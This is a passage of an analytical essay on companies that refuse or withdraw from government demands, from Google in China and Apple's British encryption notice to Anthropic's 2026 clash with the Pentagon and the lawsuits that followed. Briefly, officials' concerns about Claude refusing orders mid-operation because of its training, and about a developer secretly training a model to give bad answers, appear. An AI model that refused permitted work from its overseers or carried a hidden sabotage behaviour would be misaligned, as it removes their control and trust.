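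Hirschman thought that the possibility of exit makes voice stronger, because people listen more carefully to a critic who could leave. Leaving tends to end the critic's influence, and those in charge may be glad to see a troublesome critic go. A company that only threatens to leave has not yet given up anything for its principles, and it still has its users and something to bargain with.

### Google's departure from Chinese search

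In January 2006 Google opened Google.cn, a search engine for China that left out results the Chinese government banned. The company argued that people in China were better off with a censored service than with none. *A new approach to China* (2010), which Google posted on January 12, reported that hackers operating from China had stolen some of the company's intellectual property and tried to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. They got into only two accounts and did not see the text of any messages. But Google also found that outsiders had routinely been getting into the accounts of dozens of other people who campaigned for human rights in China. It said it would stop censoring its results and would talk to Chinese officials about whether it could legally run an unfiltered search engine.

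Google had so far only threatened to leave, and Chinese officials did not give way. On March 22, in an update to *A new approach to China* (2010), Google wrote that the officials had been "crystal clear" that self-censorship was a "non-negotiable legal requirement". That day it began redirecting visitors from Google.cn to its uncensored site in Hong Kong.

Google kept its researchers and sales staff in mainland China, so officials could still put pressure on it. In June they threatened to revoke the licence it needed to run a website there. Google then replaced the automatic redirect with a page that linked to the Hong Kong site, according to Index on Censorship's *Google adopt “new approach” in Chinese censorship battle* (2010).

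Chinese officials argued that a foreign company must obey the law of the country it operates in, and that internet controls kept China stable. American and British officials make the first argument too, but they can add that, unlike in China, voters and independent judges can change the law.

Google had about a third of the Chinese search market when it left, and Baidu had most of the rest. By late 2013 Google's share was under 2 percent by one count, and since 2014 China has blocked most of its services. Google gave up its place in a market that now has more than a billion internet users.

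Chinese policy did not move in Google's direction. In its 2025 report on internet freedom, the American watchdog Freedom House gave China 9 points out of 100, tying it with Myanmar for the lowest score in the world. Vesteinsson, writing in the next edition, again placed China among the worst countries. It would be unfair to blame Google's departure for this, since Google had tried cooperating for four years and, by its own account, the restrictions had tightened in the last of them. Google probably had very little influence to lose by leaving.

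The departure drew attention abroad to Chinese censorship. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton raised the hacking in a speech on internet freedom nine days after Google's announcement. But Chinese censors suppressed Google's reasons for leaving, so many of the people most affected never heard them.

Google's withdrawal from China did not bind its later managers. In August 2018 The Intercept revealed that the company was building a censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly. The prototype reportedly linked searches to users' phone numbers, which would have made it easier for the police to find out who had searched for what. Google's employees protested, and Vice President Mike Pence publicly called on the company to stop. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate hearing that Dragonfly had been "terminated", according to *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee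 Hearing* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2019). The prospect of business in China had nearly led Google to reverse a refusal it had described as a matter of principle.

### Apple and the secret British notice

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary give a company a *technical capability notice*. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) explains that a notice obliges the company to maintain the ability to help when investigators bring a warrant, but does not itself authorise surveillance. The obligation can include removing encryption that the company has applied. The company can ask for a review and then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for surveillance cases. It needs the home secretary's permission to reveal that the notice exists.

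In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple a notice about its online storage service, iCloud. An optional iCloud setting called Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to most of a user's stored data on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read that data even with a warrant. The Washington Post reported the notice on February 7. Two weeks later, Apple stopped letting people in Britain turn the setting on.

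Apple told its customers that ten kinds of data, including backups, photos and notes, would lose the option of end-to-end encryption in Britain. Messages, FaceTime calls, stored passwords and health records would stay end-to-end encrypted. The company said "we have never built a backdoor or master key" and promised that it never would. It did not mention the notice, but its customers could see that something had changed, unlike Yahoo's in 2008.

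Whether this counts as a refusal is debatable. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) concluded that Apple seems to have "effectively complied". Without the setting, Apple holds the keys to a British user's backups and can hand over the contents when a warrant requires it, which is roughly what the Home Office wanted. But the first notice covered Apple's users worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, and Apple kept the setting available in every other country, so in effect it complied for new British users and refused for everyone else.

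Apple cannot remotely switch off the setting for British users who had already turned it on. It said they would have to switch it off themselves within a certain period or lose the use of their accounts. By November 19, 2026, Apple still had not set a deadline, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

The government put its case most clearly in a statement that Martin reported. Like the supporters of the Burr–Feinstein bill, the government argued that a warrant should work online as it does for a house or a car, and it objected to decisions about public safety being made "in the boardrooms of technology companies". On this view, the notice only required Apple to keep giving help it had lawfully given for years. This argument is strong, because police had long been able to get iCloud backups with a warrant, and Apple had introduced the setting without asking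 anyone's permission. The main objection, as in 2016, is that the means of access could leak. A less scrupulous government could also make the same demand.

### How much of the British retreat was Apple's doing

Seven months after the first notice, Britain appeared to give way. On August 19, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. She said she had worked on this for months with President Trump and Vice President JD Vance. City AM's *UK backs down on plans to force Apple to share encrypted user data* reports that a US official told the Financial Times that Vance had negotiated the understanding. It also quotes a British official as saying of forcing Apple to break its encryption, "we can't and we won't".

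The Trump administration had its own reasons to intervene. The notice reportedly covered Americans' data, and The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* notes that the two countries' data-sharing agreement bars each from deliberately targeting the other's citizens. That July, the Financial Times quoted a British official as saying Vance was "very annoyed". American anger seems to have mattered more to British ministers than the loss of one security setting.

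Apple helped create this pressure. PetaPixel's *Britain Drops Demand to Access Apple User Data* (2025) reports that the company lobbied in Washington for months, and the withdrawal gave it a visible grievance to lobby about. If Apple had quietly built what the Home Office wanted, American officials might still have objected once the story leaked, but they would have been trying to undo an existing system.

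Later events make it easier to separate Apple's influence from Washington's. In September 2025 the Home Office reportedly issued a second notice, limited to British users. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the three tribunal judges now handling the case, cite a Financial Times report that the US government was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw its demand. On October 6 the tribunal dismissed Apple's legal claim because of a "change in circumstances". Bernard Keenan, a legal scholar at University College London, told Computer Weekly that the two sides might have reached an arrangement acceptable to both, in which Britain kept its access to British users' data.

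The first notice ended within months of American pressure. For more than a year since that pressure stopped, Apple has been unable to restore the setting in Britain. The comparison is imperfect, because the second notice is narrower and easier to defend. Still, Britain's retreat protected the people on whose behalf American officials had complained, but not the British customers who had lost the setting. Washington therefore deserves most of the credit for ending the first notice, and Apple a smaller share.

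Apple returned to court in July 2026, and so far it has made more progress on secrecy than on encryption. The Home Office argued that confirming the notice would help hostile actors. The judges rejected this argument on November 19 because newspapers had already reported the notice, based on what the judges found to be authorised government briefings. *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (Administrative Court Blog, 2026) notes that officials had also produced no assessment showing that earlier disclosures in the case had done harm. Keenan and Basri write that no court had previously confirmed a notice of this kind against the government's wishes.

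Apple shares this success with Privacy International and Liberty, two campaign groups that brought their own claim. The judges have not decided whether the notice is lawful and expect to hold a full hearing in the first half of 2027. They can hear two of Apple's five arguments entirely in public, according to *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). One is that the Act does not let ministers regulate the security a company offers its customers. If Apple wins on that point, it will have protected other companies too, without Washington's help.

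### Signal, WhatsApp and the Online Safety Act

Signal and WhatsApp had already threatened to leave Britain over the Online Safety Bill, which Parliament debated in 2022 and 2023. The bill proposed to let Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a service to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse material, even in private messages. Signal and WhatsApp encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. To obey such an order, they would have to scan messages on people's phones before encrypting them, or weaken the encryption.

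In February 2023 Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, said that Signal would leave Britain rather than weaken its encryption. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, said soon afterwards that WhatsApp would rather be blocked there than weaken its own. Child-protection groups and the police raised the serious objection that technology companies' reports of abuse images lead to hundreds of arrests a month in Britain, and a company that cannot see its users' messages has far less to report.

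On September 6, 2023, Lord Parkinson, a junior minister, told the House of Lords that Ofcom could require scanning only where it was technically feasible, and only with technology accredited as accurate enough. Many newspapers reported this as a climbdown. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, denied it and said the government had not changed the bill.

She was right about the text. The power became section 121 of the Online Safety Act, which also lets Ofcom order a company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find suitable technology. Parliament had added some safeguards, including one requiring Ofcom to obtain an expert's report before issuing a notice. But ministers did not write Parkinson's assurance about feasibility into the Act. A court may consult a minister's words in Parliament when a statute is ambiguous, but the assurance would not stop a later government from deciding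 that the technology had become good enough.

Ofcom has moved slowly. In December 2024 it began consulting on how accurate scanning technology would have to be. In the safety codes it published that month, it asked many services to check publicly shared images against databases of known abuse material, but did not extend this to private messages. As of early December 2026, Ofcom does not appear to have ordered any encrypted messaging service to scan, and both Signal and WhatsApp still operate in Britain.

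The two companies can claim a modest success, since they got a public assurance and several years of restraint without losing any users. It is less clear how much their threats contributed. Security researchers and members of the House of Lords were making the same technical objections, and no scanning method had persuaded most cryptographers that it was safe, so Ofcom might have hesitated anyway.

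The assurance also covered only one statute. Sixteen months after Parkinson spoke, the Home Office used the Investigatory Powers Act against Apple, and an order under that Act could in principle also apply to a messaging service. WhatsApp asked to join Apple's case, but the tribunal refused in July 2025, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*.

### Lavabit closes

Apple could give up one setting in one country with little effect on its overall size, but Ladar Levison's only business was Lavabit, a small encrypted email service in Texas with about 400,000 accounts. In June 2013 the FBI wanted information about one of its users, whom a mistakenly published document later identified as Edward Snowden. Levison resisted an order to help collect records of the user's messages. Prosecutors then obtained a warrant for the private keys that protected every user's connections.

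The government wanted one person's data, had a court's authority to get it, and promised to discard everyone else's. Levison's delays were partly to blame for the escalation. He had offered to collect the data for a fee, but prosecutors considered the offer inadequate, partly because he would not have supplied the data in real time. He thought no honest email provider could hand over the keys to everyone's mail and keep telling customers their mail was private.

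When a judge ordered him to surrender the keys, Levison delivered them as eleven pages of tiny print that the FBI could not practically use. The judge began fining him $5,000 a day. He provided usable keys two days later and closed Lavabit on August 8, telling customers that he could not legally explain why. In April 2014 an appeals court upheld the contempt finding, largely because he had not properly raised his legal objections before the first judge.

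Closing Lavabit kept the FBI from using the keys to intercept new mail. It did not change the law or produce a helpful precedent, and Levison's customers lost access to their email. The closure became well known in the months after Snowden's leaks because the sudden, unexplained shutdown made people ask what had happened. Levison relaunched the service in 2017. His sincerity is hard to question because he gave up his whole business, but an official who only wanted Lavabit gone would have had no reason to regret its closure.

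### What makes leaving effective

Withdrawing a product puts pressure on a government only if the government wants the product to stay. Chinese officials wanted a search engine that obeyed the censors, and Baidu supplied one, so Google's departure did them little harm and removed an uncooperative competitor. The Home Office objected to Advanced Data Protection itself, so Apple gave officials much of what they wanted by withdrawing it in Britain. But ministers wanted WhatsApp to stay in Britain and scan messages, so its departure would have defeated their purpose.

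The number of users matters less than how quickly they would notice and whom they would blame. Advanced Data Protection was an optional setting, and someone who had never turned it on could lose the option without any change to their phone. Withdrawing WhatsApp would have interrupted family conversations and school groups across the country at once, along with a fair amount of government business, because ministers and their advisers used it constantly. People also cannot easily switch to another messaging service unless their friends switch too.

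A powerful ally can make up for weak users, as the US government did for Apple in 2025. The ally must have something the other government needs and be willing to use it as leverage. Google had American sympathy in 2010, but Clinton's speech gave Chinese leaders no practical reason to end censorship. An ally also has its own aims. American officials stopped pressing Britain once they believed Americans' data was safe, and Apple could not make them continue on behalf of its British customers.

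## Refusing a customer's terms: Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026

A defence ministry can usually replace a software supplier, whereas families and ministers would struggle to replace WhatsApp. When a company refuses a procurement demand, the government can give the work to someone else instead of persuading the company or taking it to court. How much a refusal to sell achieves therefore depends mostly on how hard the company is to replace.

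### What makes a supplier replaceable

A government can replace a supplier if a competitor has a good enough product and accepts the terms the supplier refused. Switching takes time because the new supplier needs security clearances and engineers have to rebuild existing systems around its product. Until the switch is complete, the company that refused still has some bargaining power.

Officials can shorten this period by planning ahead. In the January 2026 memorandum that required "any lawful use" clauses, Hegseth also told the Department of War to build AI systems from parts it could replace quickly, and to document them well enough for an outsider to install a new part without the main contractor's help. In June, President Trump complained of "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the military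 and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so they could adopt the best models from several companies.

Being hard to replace can also work against a supplier. If its refusal could block something the government badly wants to do, officials have a strong reason to force it to comply and to find a substitute as fast as they can. The Pentagon could easily cope with Google's refusal in 2018 and let it pass, but it depended on Anthropic in 2026 and reacted far more harshly.

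### Google and Project Maven

Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, set up Project Maven in April 2017 because he worried about China's military use of AI. Drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, and Maven's software was meant to find and label objects in the footage. Google supplied image-recognition technology under a contract worth about $9 million. The officers in charge described Maven as an aid to human analysts, who would still make the decisions. The Google employees who objected thought software that identified people and vehicles would end up helping to kill people.

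After Google decided in June 2018 not to renew the contract, it published AI principles that ruled out weapons and any surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In the same document, Google said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training and veterans' health care.

Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells to armies and intelligence agencies, took over the work, and at least 21 companies have contributed to the program. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its contract for the Maven Smart System, the program's main software, to $1.3 billion.

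The program also moved towards what the protesters had feared. The Pentagon says Maven helped select targets for airstrikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen in 2024. By one account, image recognition let Maven process about 1,000 targets a day instead of fewer than 100, and language models later raised the figure to 5,000. Human operators approved or rejected the targets it proposed. There is no sign that Google's withdrawal slowed the program.

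Google removed its pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Two Google executives wrote at the time that democracies should lead in AI and that companies that share their values should help them with national security. On April 27, 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

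Google still turns down some military work. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that in February 2026 the company left a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. The public learned of this only on the day Google signed the classified agreement. A quiet withdrawal like this keeps a company's engineers off a project but gives other companies no example to follow and legislators nothing to discuss.

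### How the Pentagon came to rely on Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon got its own version, Claude Gov, which could read top-secret documents and had fewer restrictions than the public version. Claude Gov's usage policy still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin found no sign that the Pentagon objected. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting the company for 18 months, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

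Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, took over the Pentagon's AI work that August. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he found 25 pages of things he was not allowed to do with Claude, including planning strikes with missiles or bombs. He said the terms would have suited a car insurer better than a military. In the autumn, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform for the department's three million staff, and the Pentagon asked for permission to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its two red lines, which were bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons.

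Michael tried to show that even two exceptions were unworkable. He asked Anthropic's negotiators to imagine hundreds of drones attacking a base at night, with only an AI-guided laser able to stop them. By his account, they granted an exception. When he then described hypersonic missiles that left 90 seconds to respond, he says they told him that this might be an exception too, but that he should call them each time. Anthropic has called this story "patently false". Michael repeated the main point in a court declaration, dating the conversation to a meeting on December 4, 2025.

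### The Venezuela episode

In early January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Officials monitoring the raid had Claude on their screens through Palantir's software. Soon afterwards, according to *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026), an Anthropic official discussed the operation with a Palantir executive at a routine meeting. The executive came away thinking that Anthropic disapproved, and told the Pentagon.

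Michael gave a more alarming account, saying Anthropic had implied that it might withdraw the software or add a guardrail to block an operation it disliked. Anthropic denied this and said the two companies had discussed only technical matters. In court, Michael cited a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive but did not identify anything the company had done to interfere with the raid. According to an American Enterprise Institute essay, President Trump and General Dan Caine had described the raid in enough detail to give Anthropic good reason to ask whether its technology was involved.

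According to the court record, the Pentagon was already demanding "all lawful purposes" in the autumn. The Congressional Research Service presents the demand as a result of this episode, but that cannot be the whole explanation. The raid seems to have made an existing disagreement urgent. Hegseth signed the instruction on "any lawful use" on January 9, and three days later said in a speech that the Pentagon would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

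There was also political distrust. Anthropic had lobbied against a federal law that would have stopped states from regulating AI, and in 2025 it had refused to let contractors for federal law enforcement agencies use Claude for some surveillance tasks. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of spreading fear to win favourable regulation, which it denies.

### From the ultimatum to the designation

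Hegseth met Amodei at the Pentagon on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that plenty of other vendors would never ask for a veto over the military. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He said that otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk and might also invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

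His remark about other vendors was partly a bluff. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) quotes a defence official saying the Pentagon was still negotiating only because "we need them and we need them now". No other model was yet in use for the military's most sensitive work, though Elon Musk's xAI had signed a contract to supply one and the Pentagon was speeding up its talks with OpenAI and Google.

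Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier and to keep Claude available until it had done so.

Trump responded at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened criminal consequences if the company did not help. Hegseth then posted that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

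Anthropic received the formal designation on March 4. The government normally reserves this label for companies it suspects of ties to hostile foreign states (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The designation was much narrower than Hegseth's post had indicated. According to Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. Courts have since disagreed about whether the designation was lawful.

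On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. By then the United States was at war with Iran, and the military was using Claude to help identify targets. On September 11, after that deadline, officials still expected to need until October to move the last classified work (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, and they are no longer part of Maven. In about seven months, and during a war, the Pentagon had replaced a supplier that officials had called indispensable.

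### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon's most basic argument was that a supplier that forbids a lawful use of its product makes a decision that belongs to officials whom the public can remove. The same principle would apply to a supplier whose politics Anthropic's admirers disliked. Albergotti recalls that Musk reportedly cut off satellite internet access during a Ukrainian military operation because he feared escalation.

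Albergotti also compares Anthropic with a fighter jet manufacturer, which might warn that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G-force but would not ask for a guarantee that no pilot will ever exceed it. The military would weigh that warning against the danger from whatever was chasing the pilot.

Michael's second argument was practical. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), he describes realising after the Venezuela raid that the software might go down, or a guardrail might trigger a refusal, in the middle of the next operation. The Pentagon had no alternative if that happened. He also feared that a rogue developer could secretly train a model to give the military bad answers, and he did not think anyone could list in advance every exception that three million people might need.

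The negotiations had covered many issues, but only the two that sounded most frightening reached the press. Michael believed that Anthropic was leaking those two to recruit OpenAI's researchers and attract customers who disliked Trump. On surveillance, he said that spying on Americans was not the Pentagon's business, and that AI companies had no standing to object to the use of purchased data when they bought databases and scraped the internet themselves.

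The argument about authority is strong, and Anthropic largely accepted it, but it does not follow that a company must sell. Michael never needed to prove that, because the Pentagon could buy from someone else if Anthropic's terms were unacceptable. Amodei had told him so during the talks.

The fear of failure combines two risks. One is that Anthropic would remotely switch off a working system. The company testified that it could not access, alter or shut down a model running on the military's classified networks, and Michael did not dispute this in the evidence before Judge Lin. The other is that Claude might refuse an order because of how Anthropic had trained it, which requires no remote access. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's answer that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them. Testing helps, but it cannot cover every situation a war might produce, so Michael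 had good reason to want a second supplier, whatever Anthropic intended.

### Anthropic's reasons

Amodei objected to the two uses on different grounds. He opposed fully autonomous weapons because he thought current AI systems made too many mistakes to choose and attack targets alone, and could kill civilians or American troops. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle, and wrote that partly autonomous ones were vital in Ukraine and that fully autonomous ones might prove critical for American defence. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted.

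The Pentagon could fairly reply that it already had a procedure for this. Its Directive 3000.09 requires developers to test autonomous weapons rigorously and commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, though a person does not have to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, so Anthropic was refusing something nobody had yet asked it to do.

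But the directive is Pentagon policy, which a defense secretary can rewrite, and in June Trump told Hegseth to update it within 90 days. On autonomous weapons, "any lawful use" therefore means little more than any use the department allows itself. Anthropic also had some reason to doubt how cautious the department would be, because Hegseth's January memorandum told officials to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend.

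Amodei argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy personal records without a warrant, which mattered less when analysts had to go through them by hand and could study only a few people closely. AI removes that limit, and a promise to obey the law does not address the problem because the law permits the purchase.

Anthropic had a stronger case here than on weapons. The fighter-jet comparison does not apply, because the worry is that the product will work well. Michael's answers were also weak. AI companies collect a lot of data, but they cannot arrest anyone. Although the Pentagon is not the FBI, it includes the National Security Agency, the country's main electronic spying service.

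The democratic objection still has some force. Members of both parties in Congress have criticised the purchase of personal data, and Congress could ban it. A company that refuses without waiting for Congress puts its own judgment first, even if only for its own product.

### How narrow the red lines were

Anthropic's two exceptions still allowed almost all military work. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the things Claude already did for the Pentagon. The surveillance exception protected only people in the United States, and Amodei said he supported lawful spying on foreigners. The weapons exception covered only systems that take humans out of the decision entirely. According to Judge Lin, Anthropic was prepared to waive its limits in specific circumstances.

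The war with Iran showed how much this allowed. Maven, then running on Claude, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One American strike during the war hit a school in Minab and, according to Amnesty International, killed 156 people, including 120 children. Amodei told Bloomberg in June that Anthropic did not know whether Claude had been involved, but that its involvement would not have violated the company's red lines.

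His answer was consistent with the policy because a person had made the final decision, which meant the weapon was not fully autonomous. But when software proposes hundreds of targets an hour, a person can approve each one without really examining it. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports a warning from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, that an operator without even a few seconds to think may become a rubber stamp.

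The narrowness of the two exceptions limited what the refusal could have achieved. If the Pentagon had accepted both in February, the Iran campaign could have gone ahead in the same way, with the same software. The narrowness also makes the Pentagon's reaction harder to explain by military need alone. Hegseth seems to have cared more about whether a supplier could set any limit than about the two uses.

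### What the other companies accepted

By the end of April, Anthropic was the only major American AI lab without a current agreement with the Pentagon. The others had all accepted some version of the "any lawful use" clause, but their contracts differed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces parts of its contract. Google's is classified, so what is known of its terms comes from press reports, and little is known about xAI's.

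| Company | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Who controls the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (its offer, which the Pentagon rejected) | No mass surveillance | No fully autonomous weapons | Anthropic before delivery, but it cannot change a deployed model |
| OpenAI, February 27 | No "unconstrained monitoring", as existing law defines it | The model may not direct weapons alone where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | OpenAI, which runs the models in the cloud |
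| OpenAI, amended March 2 | No intentional surveillance, including with bought data | Same as before | Same as before |
| xAI | No limit reported | No limit reported | Not reported |
| Google, April 27 | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance | "Should not be used for" weapons without appropriate human oversight | Google must adjust them if the government asks |

OpenAI said that its contract protected its red lines better than Anthropic's original one had. The company relied less on the contract's wording than on how it would deliver the models. They would run only in the cloud, which OpenAI considered incompatible with fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need a model on board. OpenAI engineers with security clearances would work alongside the military, and the company would use its own filters to detect misuse.

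These safeguards go further than a contractual promise in one respect, because OpenAI can check for itself whether the Pentagon is keeping to the terms. But a model in the cloud could still choose targets for a networked weapon. The weapons clause also adds little, because it forbids only what law or Pentagon policy already forbids. OpenAI says the contract fixes those rules as they stood at signing, so a later, looser policy would not apply. If a court agreed, the clause would give some protection against such a change.

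The original surveillance clause had the same weakness, and it did not mention bought data. Customers and employees protested, and within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Michael for stronger terms. The amendment forbids deliberate tracking of Americans, including with bought personal information. The Pentagon also affirmed that the NSA and its other intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. As of March 3, the two sides had agreed on the language but not formally signed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026).

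Lawyers and researchers disagree about how much the amendment restricts surveillance. It covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so an agency could argue that it collected Americans' records incidentally while looking for foreigners. The Intercept (2026) reported that Altman's explanations that week raised further doubts about how far OpenAI would go to accommodate the government.

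Google signed weaker terms eight weeks later. Its contract states that Google's models are "not intended for" mass surveillance or unsupervised weapons, but gives Google no veto over lawful uses. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that hindered the government, and that its contract lacked even OpenAI's guarantee on surveillance. Google says it shares the consensus against both uses.

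### Whether any of Anthropic's limits survived

OpenAI's clause on bought data is the best candidate for a change that Anthropic's refusal helped bring about. On February 26, Amodei had described the exact gap that the clause addresses. OpenAI left the gap open in the contract it signed the next day, and closed at least part of it by March 2. Without Amodei's refusal, few people would have known to look for the gap, and OpenAI would have faced much less pressure to go back to the Pentagon. OpenAI says it always shared this red line, so it might have asked for the change eventually, but it is still reasonable to give Anthropic some of the credit.

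The Pentagon's reasons for giving OpenAI wording so close to what it had refused Anthropic are less clear. Michael may have thought the clause added no new restriction, because he considered mass surveillance illegal anyway. The clause also refers throughout to existing law, whereas Anthropic's exceptions depended on Anthropic's own judgment of what was safe. By March the Pentagon also badly wanted a replacement for Claude, so OpenAI had some of the bargaining power that Anthropic had just lost.

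The limit did not spread to other labs. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, and Michael said he wanted all of them on "the same exact terms", but Google accepted fewer protections than OpenAI had. By then Google could point out that its competitors had accepted the clause and that refusing carried serious legal and business risks, as Anthropic's designation had shown. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

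The outcome might have been different if the labs had acted alike. OpenAI published its red lines when it signed in late February. When Google's deal became public in late April, the company said it too opposed mass surveillance and unsupervised autonomous weapons. If both had insisted on Anthropic's wording, the Pentagon would have been left with xAI, whose model might not have fully replaced Claude. Instead, each accepted the clause and negotiated its own protections, so the Pentagon could replace the one company that held out. The Pentagon's ability to switch suppliers also weakens the protection OpenAI won, because OpenAI's contract covers only its own models. An official who wants to analyse purchased records of Americans, but thinks OpenAI's contract forbids it, can use Gemini.

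## Declining to buy and punishing a refusal

The Pentagon replaced Claude with other companies' models, as any dissatisfied customer can, and Anthropic did not contest its right to do so. Anthropic sued over three further measures the government took in February and March 2026. Trump told agencies with no military role to drop Claude too, Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic, and the Pentagon formally labelled the company a risk to national security.

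Other companies have good reason to care which of these measures are lawful. A company that would lose only the disputed contract by refusing can estimate that loss beforehand and decide whether to accept it. But if officials can also drive away its other customers, it could lose most of its business.

### What a government customer may not do

The US government has nearly as much freedom as a private buyer to choose its suppliers, but the Constitution limits the reasons it can act on. Keen Umbehr, a Kansas rubbish hauler, said that county commissioners had ended his contract because he criticised them. In 1996 the Supreme Court held in his case that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation, although courts must weigh a contractor's right to speak against the government's need to get its work done.

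Officials have even less leeway when they use powers that no customer has. The National Rifle Association alleged that a New York financial regulator had threatened insurers to make them cut ties with the group because of its advocacy. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that such conduct, if proven, would violate the First Amendment.

Both rulings protect speech, but neither clearly helps a company that officials punish only for declining a contract term, even though that is also retaliation in the ordinary sense. Anthropic had declined a term and criticised it in public, so its constitutional claim depended largely on whether the refusal or the criticism had provoked the government.

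Officials seldom admit to retaliating, so judges have to infer it. They can look at how far a measure reaches beyond the disputed contract, whether it fits the danger officials describe, and whether those officials acted as if they believed in that danger. The most useful comparison is with a company that refused the same terms and kept quiet about it, but there may be no such company.

### Two statutes and two courts

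Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two laws at once. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in response to fears that foreign suppliers would slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons, but only to address the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The secretary must also find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tell Congress which alternatives he considered.

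The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), extends a similar power to the heads of other agencies. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) quotes the law's definition of the risk, which is that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to disrupt or control how it works. An agency must normally warn the supplier and hear its response before acting, but can postpone both steps if national security urgently requires it.

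A company can challenge a § 3252 designation in an ordinary federal trial court. It can challenge a FASCSA designation only in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, and must do so within 60 days. On March 9 Anthropic therefore sued in California over the § 3252 designation and petitioned the D.C. Circuit over the FASCSA designation. It had to win both cases to get back into military work.

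### Judge Lin's injunction and judgment

On March 26 Judge Lin suspended Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic and the § 3252 designation. The Pentagon could still do anything it could lawfully have done before those measures, including stop using Claude and move to other suppliers under the normal rules. The government appealed a week later but did not ask for an emergency suspension of her order. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

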